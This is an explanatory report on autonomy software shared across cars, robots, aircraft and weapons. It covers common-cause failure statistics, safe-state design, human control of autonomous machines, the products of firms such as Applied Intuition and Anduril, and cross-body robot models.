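# One autonomy software stack in cars, robots, aircraft and weapons: common failures and human control

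## Shared software, common-cause failure and human control

Autonomy software lets a vehicle, robot, aircraft or weapon sense its surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without a person steering. Engineers call this software an autonomy stack because it is built in layers, each using what adjacent layers supply. Some companies now sell one stack, or large parts of one, for cars, trucks, ships, drones and weapons. A shared autonomy stack is one used, in whole or in part, in more than one kind of machine. A domain is a class of machine and use with its own hazards and rules, so a robotaxi and an armed drone belong to different domains even if they run the same code.

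Roboticists use the similar phrase "shared autonomy" to mean that a person and a program control one machine together. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of two-handed remote operation, mentions as one example a prosthetic wrist that a camera-guided program keeps turning towards an object, with the wearer completing the grasp. This differs from a shared autonomy stack, in which several machines use the same software and possibly nobody is steering any of them.

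### The layers of a stack

The lowest layer is the operating system and the hardware interface, which collects readings from sensors and passes commands to motors. Many robots use Robot Operating System 2, a framework that carries messages between components, for part of this work. A common interface can hide differences between devices. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a simulated motor and a real one can accept identical commands but differ in delay, stiffness and how they fail.

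Perception, planning and control come above that. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the sequence in a car. Cameras, radar and laser scanners deliver raw data, which the software matches to a map to work out where the car is. Perception software then finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their speeds, and a prediction step forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory that accounts for these objects, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Control runs fast and depends heavily on the body it moves. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that *Physical AI* uses as an example, a neural network sets new joint targets 50 times a second while the motor servos correct towards them 500 times a second.

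An orchestration layer at the top of the stack turns a person's goal into tasks for several machines and tracks their progress. For example, when someone orders a search of a harbour, the software assigns each boat a sector and redraws the sectors if a boat drops out.

Some products no longer separate the layers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera image to steering with a single neural network. Robotics has a similar design in the vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Sources differ on how far the car industry has adopted this approach, known as end-to-end learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez see it becoming a dominant commercial strategy, while *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the current driving stack as still predominantly modular, with a growing number of AI parts.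 A supplier with a modular stack can reuse the planner in another machine without the perception software, but a single network has no separate planner, so the supplier has to reuse the network itself or the data and methods that produced it.

Much of the system, starting with its training data, is outside the machine. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-step method in which a network learns to imitate human driving from fleet recordings and is then trained on rare cases, many of them synthetic, with a reward for safe behaviour. Developers also use simulation for testing. They run the software first against a modelled machine, then on the real control computer with the rest of the machine simulated, and only later on a road or in a workshop. After release, they send over-the-air software updates to machines in service. Driverless vehicles usually also have remote assistance, in which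 people at a distance respond to the vehicle's requests for guidance without steering it continuously.

Two products can share any one of these and nothing else. The table gives invented examples of the fault they would then share.

| Shared part | A fault both products would inherit |
|---|---|
| Operating system and hardware interface | A clock error that leaves every layer above with stale data |
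| Perception | A kind of object that neither product recognises |
| Planning | The same bad manoeuvre in the same rare situation |
| Control | An unstable response to certain commands, if the bodies are alike |
| Orchestration layer | Wrong tasks, or none, going out to many machines |
| Training data and simulation | A situation missing from the training and the tests of both |
| Over-the-air updates | A bad release that reaches both within hours |
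| Remote assistance | One call centre or network whose loss leaves both without help |

So a claim that two machines "run the same stack" is not very informative until one knows which rows apply. Even two robots of the same type may share less than one would expect. *Physical AI* lists differences in camera placement, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware that can change how the same model behaves. It advises treating the whole compatible configuration, including weights, calibration and firmware, as the thing that was tested. New weights combined with an old unit convention can turn a useful correction into an unintended movement.

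### Common-cause failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". In machines that run the same software, the root cause may be a fault in the code or the trained model, a shared input such as a wrong map, or a shared dependency such as a mobile network. Two invented examples show why such failures need separate treatment.

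If each of 1,000 machines has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the daily number is √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1. Some days have no failures and others have two or three, but a day with ten or more occurs only about once in 25,000 years.

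If every failure instead comes from one shared fault, either all the machines fail or none does. The expected number is still 1, but the standard deviation is now 1,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. On average, the entire fleet fails on one day in 1,000, and no machine fails on the other 999. An operator who reports only the average failure rate would report the same figure for both fleets.

Real fleets lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failures. If 5% of each machine's failure probability comes from a shared fault and the rest from faults of its own, the whole fleet fails on one day in 20,000, roughly once in 55 years, and the standard deviation of daily failures is about 7. A company a few years old could therefore have no fleet-wide failures on its record, and an outsider could learn almost nothing about the 5% from that.

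The second example concerns backup. Engineers often install two channels, say two braking computers, so that one can take over from the other. Let each channel fail with probability p = 0.0001 in some period. If the two are independent, both fail with probability p², or one in 100 million. The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. It splits each channel's failures into a fraction β that strikes both channels at once and a remainder that strikes one alone:

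P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.05, the shared term is 0.000005 and the independent term is 0.000095 squared, or about 0.000000009. The probability of joint failure is therefore about one in 200,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% of failures that the two channels share, since the shared term is about 550 times the independent term.

By the same formula, a third identical channel would lower the total risk by about 0.2%, because the shared term would not change. Making every channel ten times as reliable would lower the risk tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Halving β would halve the risk. This is the argument for dissimilar redundancy (backup by components of different design) and for its software version, N-version programming, which takes a vote among the outputs of separately written programs.

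Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give 1% to 10% as the usual range of β for well-designed redundant equipment and call 5% realistic, with higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. They also show that the β for pairs of components is a poor guide to how large groups fail. They set several failure models to the same β for any two components and compared systems of 30 components. At β = 5%, the average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.05 to 1.91, depending on the model. At β = 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15. Two fleets with the same β for every pair of machines can therefore differ several-fold in how many machines fail together.

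These ranges come from equipment that wears out, which software does not. Two copies of a program contain the same faults from the start, and given the same input in the same state they will normally fail in the same way, which would put β close to 1. Identical cars in a fleet avoid failing together mostly because they drive on different streets at different times. A date calculation error, or a bad map sent to every car overnight, removes that protection. Operating data on shared software failures are scarce, so any β assigned to a fleet's software is largely a guess.

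For automated driving, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows developers to test redundant channels separately only if the channels have no failure modes in common, or if the statistics account for the dependence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes faults from performance limits, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. Technical barriers can often stop a fault from spreading. Using different kinds of sensors reduces the performance limits they share but does not eliminate them. For example, a camera and a laser scanner may both perform poorly in heavy fog.

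None of this concerns sharing *between* domains, for which the closest experience comes from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), lists what can make similar components fail together across reactor units or different systems: shared hardware, design, maintenance, operating practice and environment. In a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant, packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one cause would not stop both, but they had a subcomponent in common.

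In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. This suggests that coupling weakens with distance, which is somewhat reassuring for companies selling one stack for trucks and boats. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the database records events unit by unit, so analysts have to infer cross-unit failures by comparing reports, and because reactor pumps, unlike software, can't be replaced overnight through a network. The agency's standard models also contain no term for failures that cross from one *system* to another. The handbook calls this omission nonconservative, meaning that it understates the risk.

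### Safe states

A machine's safe state is the condition it falls back to when it cannot continue, such as stopping, idling, landing or holding fire. The right safe state depends on the type of machine and its situation. In the examples of *Physical AI*, a moving base may brake, but a gripper may have to keep holding its load, and a robot that balances on two legs will fall if a shutdown cuts power to its joints. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a boat drifts if it cuts its engine.

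Choosing the wrong fallback can do more harm than the original fault. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotaxi in San Francisco whose perception software misread the situation after a collision with a pedestrian. The planner began to pull over, which is normally cautious, and the car dragged the person along the street. The safe response was to stay still. The example also shows how an error in one layer can pass into the next, since the planner responded correctly to wrong information from the perception software.

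Code that detects a fault may suit both a taxi and a drone, but the response to the fault has to differ, which limits how much of a stack can move between domains unchanged. An update written for one machine can also disrupt another's fallback, so *Physical AI* recommends retesting the affected safety functions after each change and releasing it to a small group of machines first. It also warns that a release can improve a fleet's overall results while making one hardware version perform worse.

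It can be unsafe for many machines to enter their safe states at once. *Physical AI* describes an arrangement in which a program on the machine grants the supervising software a lease, which is permission to issue task commands until a deadline. The supervisor must keep renewing the lease, and the program checks each renewal before accepting it. If the supervisor crashes or the network fails, the lease expires and the machine starts its fallback by itself. Commands that arrive late cannot restore the expired lease. This is sound design for a single robot. But if one supervisor controls a thousand machines, a single crash makes their leases expire at about the same time, and they all enter their safe states together. Whether that is safe depends on where the machines are. Several hundred cars stopped on main roads are a greater hazard than one stopped in a side street.

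### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control refer to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in* the loop if the machine cannot take a given action without their input or approval. A person is *on* the loop if they watch the machine act by itself and can step in. A person is *out* of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

*SAPS* (2026) describes a system with a person in the loop. At every control step, a vision-language-action model proposes a movement for a robot arm, and the system blends the proposal with the operator's commands. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) puts the driver on the loop. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the driver chooses a destination, the car does all the driving, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over instantly. When a homing missile accepts no commands after launch, its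 crew is out of the loop for the rest of the flight.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" fit individual decisions better than whole machines. When a driverless taxi requests a remote assistant's permission to pass a parked lorry, a person is in the loop for that choice but out of the loop for nearly every other. The labels also don't show whether the person could change the outcome. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if a supervisor needs three seconds to grasp a problem, the car travels about 42 metres in that time.

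Common-cause failure makes that difficulty worse. Both fleets of 1,000 machines have the same average failure rate, so staffing based on that average would give each fleet one remote assistant. When faults are independent, about one machine fails a day, and the assistant can easily handle it. When a shared fault strikes, all 1,000 machines need help on the same day, which at five minutes each is 83 hours of work.

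Meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, requires that people remain responsible for what an autonomous system does and have enough understanding, time and power to intervene. A person who approves a strike in two seconds based on a label on a screen may be in the loop but still lack meaningful control.

### Rarer, larger, or both

There is a serious argument for sharing. A stack that runs in more machines encounters more rare situations, and each one can provide training data or lead to a fix for all the other machines. Sharing also gives a small boat maker the benefit of a large car programme's testing, which it could hardly afford on its own. If sharing makes individual failures less frequent, it prevents deaths that would have occurred a few at a time.

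The same step can also make machines fail together. If a shared stack cuts the daily failure probability of each of the 1,000 machines tenfold, to 0.0001, but every remaining failure is common to all of them, the expected number of failures drops from 1 a day to 0.1. But all 1,000 would fail on the same day about once in 27 years, which would practically never happen if their failures were independent. Whether this is better overall depends on how much more harm a thousand failures do on one day than spread over several years. The difference may be small for broken-down delivery robots, but it could be very large for vehicles that block ambulances or weapons that all misjudge the same kind of target.

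The open questions are whether sharing software across domains makes failures rarer, larger, or both, and how much control people keep when a shared fault occurs. No known accident has yet spread from civilian vehicles to weapons through shared software. The direct evidence comes from single fleets, and applying it across domains is an inference whose strength depends on which layers the machines share.

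## Applied Intuition: one platform for cars, trucks, warships and drones

Applied Intuition, of Sunnyvale, California, sells software for cars, trucks, mining and farm machines, warships and armed drones, and counts 18 of the 20 largest carmakers among its customers. *Building Physical AI That Moves the World*, a page on its website, uses the slogan "One Platform for All Moving Machines". The company's own documents support a narrower claim than the slogan, because the products they describe mostly share development tools and an operating system, and share much less of the software that recognises objects and chooses actions. This limited sharing matters because Applied Intuition seems the company most likely to have one autonomy stack for civilian and military machines.

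### From simulators to destroyers

Qasar Younis, the chief executive, and Peter Ludwig, the chief technology officer, founded Applied Intuition in 2017 and began by selling simulators to developers of self-driving cars. Sourcery's *1st Look Inside Applied Intuition's $15B Physical AI Garage*, a 2026 interview with both founders, lists Vehicle OS (an operating system for vehicles), self-driving software and defence products as later additions. The company also entered defence by selling tools. In 2022 it won a contract worth up to $49 million over two years to supply software tools for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (Breaking Defense, 2022).

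Applied Intuition acquired EpiSci in February 2025 to expand into aircraft and ships. EpiSci, founded in 2012, wrote AI software for uncrewed aircraft, ship tracking and missile-tracking satellites. Albon (2025), in *Applied Intuition acquires AI software firm EpiSci*, noted that Applied Intuition had until then worked mostly on land vehicles. The Air Force had already used EpiSci's software in the first dogfights between an F-16 and the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet that software can fly. In *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space* (2025), Applied Intuition presented EpiSci's tactical software as a match for its own simulation, validation and integration tools.

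Two families of military products, Axion and Acuity, followed three months later. Applied Intuition's *Axion and Acuity* (2025) describes Axion as a set of tools for simulation, mission control and training target-recognition models, and Acuity as the software on board the machine. Acuity comes as separate products for air combat, surveillance and strike, boats, ground vehicles, perception, electronic warfare and battle management.

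On 20 July 2026, Applied Intuition announced Drone Stack, autonomy software for surveillance and strike that aircraft makers can buy already installed on a computer called Axle (*Drone Stack*, 2026). The software plans missions, navigates, coordinates several aircraft, recognises and tracks targets, and attacks them under set rules of engagement. Nine days later, Applied Intuition and AeroVironment announced a deal to put Acuity's surveillance and strike software on the Mayhem 10, a drone that can be launched from the air or ground and can carry a warhead. AeroVironment's *AV and Applied Intuition Establish Strategic Collaboration to Advance Uncrewed Teaming* (2026) says the drone has a range of more than 100 kilometres and that one operator will supervise a team of them as they find, track and engage targets.

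In October 2026 Applied Intuition reached an agreement with Nissan and won a US Navy production contract to put perception software on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), the system uses images from the ship's cameras and infrared sensors to detect, classify and track nearby vessels. It marks them on a display for the sailors on watch and warns of any on a dangerous course. It also sends the contacts and their predicted movements to the ship's combat information centre.

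The contract also pays for a retraining loop. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), which cites Breaking Defense for the contract's $25 million value, describes how software on the ship selects useful recordings and sends them ashore by satellite. Engineers there retrain the models and send them back as over-the-air updates, so the ship doesn't have to return to port. An earlier prototype had collected thousands of hours of recordings, but the company kept it disconnected from other ship systems to move quickly. The new system is connected to them, which makes it more useful to the crew but also means that a bad update could disrupt more of the ship's systems.

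### What the products share

Applied Intuition's documents often leave unclear how much its products share. For instance, they describe Drone Stack as following the same "approach" as the commercial products and meeting the same validation "standards", but two programs could do both without sharing any code. The table separates the layers.

| Layer | Civilian products | Military products | Evidence of sharing |
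|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and data tools | Development of cars and trucks | Development and testing for all US services | Good |
| Operating system | Vehicle OS in cars and trucks | Vehicle OS on Army vehicles; a version for drone ships planned | Good on land, only plans at sea |
| Training data | Cars, trucks, mining and construction machines | Ship sensors, plus "all vehicle forms" for drones | A claim without details |
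| Perception models | Self-Driving System | Acuity on destroyers; target recognition on drones | Common software within defence, no public link to cars |
| Driving or flying policy | Networks that turn sensor data into controls | Written rules combined with learned modules | Likely only for off-road driving |

The simulation and data tools are the clearest case. Sourcery reports that the company built them for the self-driving industry and now sells them to both commercial and military customers. Albon independently reports the same. In May 2026 the Pentagon's AI office made the tools the basis of a programme called Autonomy Factory. Applied Intuition (2026) announced that every military service will be able to develop, test and certify autonomous systems in this one environment.

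A shared simulator can produce common failures in products that have no code in common. If the simulator renders fog too thinly, every perception program tuned and tested in it may pass with the same weakness, including programs from rival companies. Applied Intuition also sells its own autonomy software, so it competes with some of the firms likely to use its simulator.

Ludwig told Sourcery that the company uses a single operating system for every kind of vehicle it works on. The best evidence comes from a 2025 Army trial, which Applied Intuition describes in *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (2025). Army leaders challenged the company to put its commercial technology on a military vehicle, and ten days later its engineers delivered a self-driving Infantry Squad Vehicle, a troop carrier with no roof, doors or windscreen. It used Vehicle OS and the company's off-road driving software,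 and a small robot turned the steering wheel and pressed the pedals. Soldiers then used it for two weeks of exercises in Louisiana, during which the engineers sent it updates.

The defence contractor SNC (2025) named the same layer, Vehicle OS, as part of a second military vehicle, a planned autonomous air-defence vehicle that would also use Acuity's ground software and Axion's mission control. For ships there is so far only a memorandum, which Applied Intuition and the shipbuilder HII signed in April 2026. It sets out plans to cooperate on putting what Applied Intuition (2026) called its "commercial operating system software" into ROMULUS, a family of drone ships then under construction, but doesn't show that any ship runs the software.

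Two machines that run Vehicle OS may run different parts of it. Applied Intuition advertises that it installs only the services a given vehicle needs. The truck maker TRATON is building its own version from Applied Intuition's components, open-source components and its own, with full release due in 2028. A fault in the core could therefore affect both a truck and an Army vehicle, while a fault in an optional service might affect only one of them. An outsider would need a list of the components and version numbers in each product to tell which ones a fault could affect.

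Several military products share perception software. The destroyer system runs on Acuity's perception platform, and the company sells Acuity Perception as target-recognition software for any machine. A destroyer and a drone may not use the same trained model, however. The destroyer's system detects ships from the bridge, while the drone's detects targets below it on land or water, and Axion includes a tool that lets military analysts train their own recognition models. The same mistake would also have different consequences. If the software mislabels a fishing boat on a destroyer's display, a sailor can check by looking out of the window. On a drone that selects targets, the label may determine what it attacks, and the operator may have several other drones to watch.

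Applied Intuition's products seem to differ most in the layer that chooses actions. Ludwig describes the commercial self-driving software as end-to-end. The company's *Advancing the Digital Mission Space for Air Dominance* (2025) describes a different design for Acuity, in which former fighter pilots and other veterans break a mission into separate behaviours and engineers write most of the core ones as explicit rules. The engineers use machine learning where it has a clear advantage, such as pointing sensors or refining a manoeuvre. The company acknowledges that rules need constant updating and cope badly with unforeseen conditions, and that learned modules are hard to validate and can fail in rare cases.

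The air-combat software almost certainly began as a separate program from any car software. Applied Intuition cites the X-62 flights as proof of Acuity, but Albon reports that EpiSci's dogfights took place before Applied Intuition bought the company, when Acuity didn't yet exist as a product. Off-road driving software is the likely exception, since a quarry and a military training area present similar problems and the Army had asked for commercial technology.

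The company says that Acuity's "core architecture" is common to its ground, sea and air systems. An architecture is the plan for how modules fit together, so these systems might share many modules or hardly any. If they share many, a fault in one of those modules could affect a boat, a drone and an Army truck. It would not affect civilian cars unless they used the same module.

### "Data from all vehicle forms"

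Drone Stack contains the company's boldest claim about sharing between domains. Applied Intuition says that it has "nearly a decade of data from all vehicle forms informing its model", and that it can embed this "proprietary database" on a drone so that the drone flies by itself without GPS.

This can't be literally true, because the company measures its vehicle data in petabytes, far more than a small drone's computer can hold. The drone must carry something smaller, such as a trained model, a map or a selection of reference images. Much of the decade also predates the company's move into aircraft, so the older data must come from land vehicles, simulation or EpiSci's work before the company bought it.

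Data from trucks could plausibly help a drone by teaching a neural network general visual skills, such as following a moving object or coping with shadows. Developers often train a network on a large body of general data before adapting it to a special task. Truck footage would be less useful for navigation. A drone without GPS usually estimates its movement from cameras and motion sensors, then corrects the accumulated error by matching the ground below to stored images. Truck footage would be a poor source of those images because it shows the sides of buildings from two or three metres up, whereas the drone sees their roofs.

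The company could measure the road data's effect by training two versions of the drone's model, one with that data and one without, and flying both over the same routes. *Drone Stack* reports no such comparison and doesn't list which vehicles supplied the data or how much they supplied. When Ludwig explained to Sourcery how the company pools data for its self-driving models, he named cars, trucks, mining and construction, but not defence.

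Data probably flows mainly from civilian products to military ones. Applied Intuition sells the Pentagon a version of its tools that is housed in a shipping container, works without a network connection and can handle classified material, so lessons learned there can't easily reach a carmaker. If the drone claim is true in its weaker sense, errors in road data, such as thousands of wrongly labelled vehicles, could leave traces in a drone's model. A fault in a drone's training data would be much less likely to reach a car.

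The claims of commercial proof warrant similar caution. *Drone Stack* lists driverless Isuzu trucks among the successes the product builds on, but earlier in 2026 Ludwig had described the Isuzu truck on display as one step short of full production, with commercial release within the next year. The figure of 18 carmakers is also less impressive than it seems, because a carmaker that buys only a simulator counts as a customer.

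### The case for sharing

Still, the makers have a good argument, which is that sharing software across many vehicles exposes rare faults sooner. Suppose a fault in some sensor software appears once in a million operating hours. Twenty patrol boats that each run 500 hours a year would encounter it about once a century, so trials would almost certainly miss it. Put the same software in 5,000 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year, and the fault appears about ten times a year. The developer learns of it when a truck pulls over on a motorway, and can fix the boats' software before the fault occurs at sea.

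Sharing also spreads the cost of development and testing. Younis told Sourcery that the military gets sturdier systems at "a fraction of the cost" because commercial customers already use the products. He compared the alternative to the Pentagon writing its own chat app to compete with WhatsApp. Matthew Niemiec, who heads the company's aerial work, likens the Axle computer to the parts that specialist suppliers sell to many carmakers, and says it lets aircraft builders concentrate on the aircraft. Neither gives figures, though the ten-day Army conversion is consistent with their claims.

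Ludwig also says end-to-end learning has made sharing easier, letting one team at Applied Intuition work on every type of vehicle. Waymo once worked on both driverless cars and trucks but closed its truck programme, in his view because the older way of building such software made them almost separate systems.

Sharing software can also speed up repairs. During Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, engineers noticed that their software was performing worse in a simulated air battle between real aircraft. They found the cause, corrected it and had the new version on the aircraft in less than 24 hours. If boats and ground vehicles had used the same module, the same correction could have fixed them too. Without sharing, each maker would have to discover the fault for itself, possibly after an accident. Where autonomy takes people out of dangerous work, delay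 also leaves them exposed to danger for longer. Mining, for example, accounts for 8% of the world's work-related deaths, according to Younis.

This argument applies to some layers of the software more than others. A million hours of driving will expose a memory leak or a clock error that would also have affected a boat, but won't show how the boat handles a following sea. The benefit is therefore greatest in the operating system and the tools, where Applied Intuition's sharing is also best documented. A new mistake in those layers would also reach the most machines. The 24-hour repair went to one aircraft. Sending it to three kinds of machine within the same day would leave very little time to check its effects on the other two.

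A buyer can accept the argument for the lower layers without accepting it for the upper ones. A navy, for example, could use the common operating system, which has millions of hours on the road, and buy the software that identifies targets from another company.

### Mission software sold separately

The US Air Force has tried something similar with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It buys the aircraft under one set of contracts and the mission software, which determines what the aircraft does in flight, under another.

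On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force gave production contracts for the aircraft to General Atomics and Anduril, a defence company known for autonomy software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts the first order at 150 or more aircraft by the end of the decade, and Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts* reports plans for about 1,000 in all. The Air Force also named a pool of six companies for the mission software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Applied Intuition is not in the pool. The summary above Novelly (2026), *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, called the six "other" companies, but they include both aircraft builders.

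The arrangement depends on a common interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It defines how mission software and aircraft exchange information, so a program written to the standard should work on any aircraft that follows it. The government owns the standard, and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* announced its publication. In February, Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported tests with Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says users can move autonomy software between aircraft in hours instead of months.

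Air Force officials present this mainly as a way to keep suppliers competing. Colonel John Dayton, who leads the service's mission systems architecture group, told a conference that separating the software would speed up its development and let more companies bid, Military Embedded Systems reported. The effect of this separation on common failures is less certain, because the interface makes two opposite outcomes easier.

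One approach is to use several programs on the same type of aircraft. If the Air Force divided 150 aircraft equally among three mission programs, a fault in one program would affect 50 aircraft. The interface would also let crews recover the grounded aircraft by loading a second company's program onto them. For that to work, the Air Force would have to keep paying for the second program and testing it on that aircraft.

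The other is one program on many aircraft. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI have advanced to the next stage, and Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) describes it as six months of competitive development. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that they are competing to be the primary supplier of mission software for the first batch. If the winner's program goes onto every aircraft, a single fault could affect all 150. If the two builders had split the order equally and each supplied its own software, as is traditional, a fault could have affected 75. An open interface could therefore leave the fleet more uniform than closed systems would have.

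If each program has a 1% chance per year of a fault that grounds every aircraft using it, the expected number of grounded aircraft is 1.5 a year whether the fleet uses one program or three. But a single program would ground the whole fleet in one year out of 100, while three programs that fail independently would all be grounded in the same year only once in a million years. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since all three companies write to the same interface and would share any ambiguity in it. A single program may also be less likely to fail, because it gets the whole testing budget.

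The Army has so far preserved more variety in one small programme. After Applied Intuition's ten-day conversion, the Army had three other companies fit their own autonomy software to the same squad vehicle. Inside Defense's *Army to put together, test out, autonomous ISVs* names them as Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI. Scout AI has also demonstrated one command directing a ground vehicle and two armed drones. An open interface can also reduce variety, as the Mayhem 10 deal shows. AeroVironment published an interface so that it could use software from different suppliers, and Applied Intuition used it to add one more weapon to the machines that run Acuity. Each maker that opens its aircraft gains a choice of software, but if they all choose the same product, the fleets become more alike.

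### One layer above the machines

US forces have been moving towards fewer suppliers of command software, which collects information from many units and machines and passes decisions back. Under its Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2), the Army had Anduril and Lockheed Martin build parallel systems for nearly a year. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, through which sensors, applications and weapons exchange information. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October that the company would extend it to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific. Another corps had begun replacing its older network with NGC2 in September.

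The programme runs on Lattice, Anduril's software platform, which was also on US Navy drone boats that failed during tests in 2025. In response to worries about dependence, Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command software, and that a common data layer lets the Army add products from many companies. This is an advantage over a closed system, but all those products need the data layer, so an outage there could cut off applications from a dozen suppliers at once. For now, the hazard lies more in the design than in current operations. At a large desert test in July, soldiers were using new drones that had no connection to NGC2. The test also exposed another shared weakness when computers overheated and soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

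Purchasing has become more concentrated, as has the technology. *Investigating dual-use technology*, by Privacy International, a campaign group critical of the trend, describes an Army contract of March 2026, worth up to $20 billion, that combines more than 120 separate purchases from Anduril. This is weaker evidence of technical sharing than NGC2, because one contract can cover many unrelated products, but it does make Anduril's next product easier to buy than a competitor's.

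Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing intelligence and other military data, has spread in a similar way. By September 2026 it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to the department's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The earlier systems may not have backed one another up. If each handled different data for a different office, losing one still left its users with nothing, and staff could introduce errors when copying information between systems. Replacing them probably makes everyday mistakes less common. But a fault in Maven can give all its users the same wrong picture, whereas a fault in an earlier system would have misled only one group. Commanders who compare notes may then miss the error because their information agrees.

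This limits how much the Air Force can gain from variety in its aircraft. Three independently written mission programs offer some protection against a fault in any one of them. But if all three receive a target's position from the same data layer and that position is wrong, they can all send their aircraft to the wrong place, even if none of the programs has a fault.

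## Robots of different shapes running the same model or firmware

Applied Intuition has not published a test of whether data from trucks improves a drone's performance, but robotics laboratories have compared joint and separate training on other machines. Some abilities transfer between robot bodies much better than others, and there are early signs that unwanted behaviors transfer too.

### How one model controls different bodies

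Many robots that handle objects now run a vision-language-action model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. Its developers started with Gemma 3, a Google model already trained to connect images and text, and added a smaller network called the action expert. Together the two networks have about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The Gemma part interprets these, and the action expert turns the result into a short sequence of movements. Robots often carry out only the beginning of this sequence before sending new images, so they can correct course.

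The training data came from many robots, videos of people, and the web. Ai and colleagues kept failed attempts in the data and labelled them for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn from poor examples without imitating them.

Robots with different bodies need a common way to describe movement if they are to share a model. An arm with six joints and an arm with seven can't use the same list of joint angles, but both can be told to move the gripper five centimetres forward, and each arm's own controller can work out the angles. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) tested this with a model trained on a six-joint arm. The model succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-joint arm from another maker. In *LAP* (2026), Zha, Hancock and colleagues went further and wrote the movements as sentences, such as "move forward 5 cm", because the underlying model had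 already been trained on language.

Machines that travel pose a similar problem of scale. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers in Navigation?*, built NaviBridge, a single model for ground robots, drones and cars. From the current camera image and four earlier ones, it predicts the next five waypoints and what the camera will show there. It expresses the step to each waypoint as

a = (p − p′) / κ

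where p is the waypoint's position in metres, p′ is the previous waypoint's position and κ is a scale for the type of machine and setting. The value of κ is 0.30 metres for indoor robots, 0.60 for outdoor robots, about 2.70 for drones and 3.50 for cars. The same output therefore moves a car almost 12 times as far as an indoor robot. This lets one network learn from all of them, but it also creates a new way to fail: an indoor robot with the car's κ would plan steps almost 12 times too long.

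Most models still need some adjustment for a new body. Developers record demonstrations on that body and use them to train the model further, a process called fine-tuning. They may change all of the model's parameters or only a small added module called an adapter. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's smaller robot model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The adapted copies differ, but they can all inherit a weakness from the original model.

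Robots can inherit a shared fault from a model before anyone adds robot data. Kong and colleagues started from a public NVIDIA video model and left its image encoder unchanged. If the encoder turns two different objects into the same numbers, no later training on robot dogs, drones or cars can separate them, and another company that builds on the same model in the same way will have the same blind spot. Separately built AI systems may also make the same errors, but these systems would do so because they contain copies of the same encoder. None of these experiments looked for such a fault, so this is an inference from the design.

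### What carries over

In the most impressive transfer so far, Ai and colleagues had Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on smaller, lighter two-armed robots and never on UR5e arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, while ten experienced human operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded in 80.6%. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but, like the model, had never folded a shirt with this one.

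π0.7 adapted its movements to the UR5e instead of replaying what it had seen. Operators of the small robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 lowered the UR5e's grippers straight down, which suits the bigger arms better. Its predecessors did well when the old and new robots were similar but fell behind it as the robots' bodies became more different.

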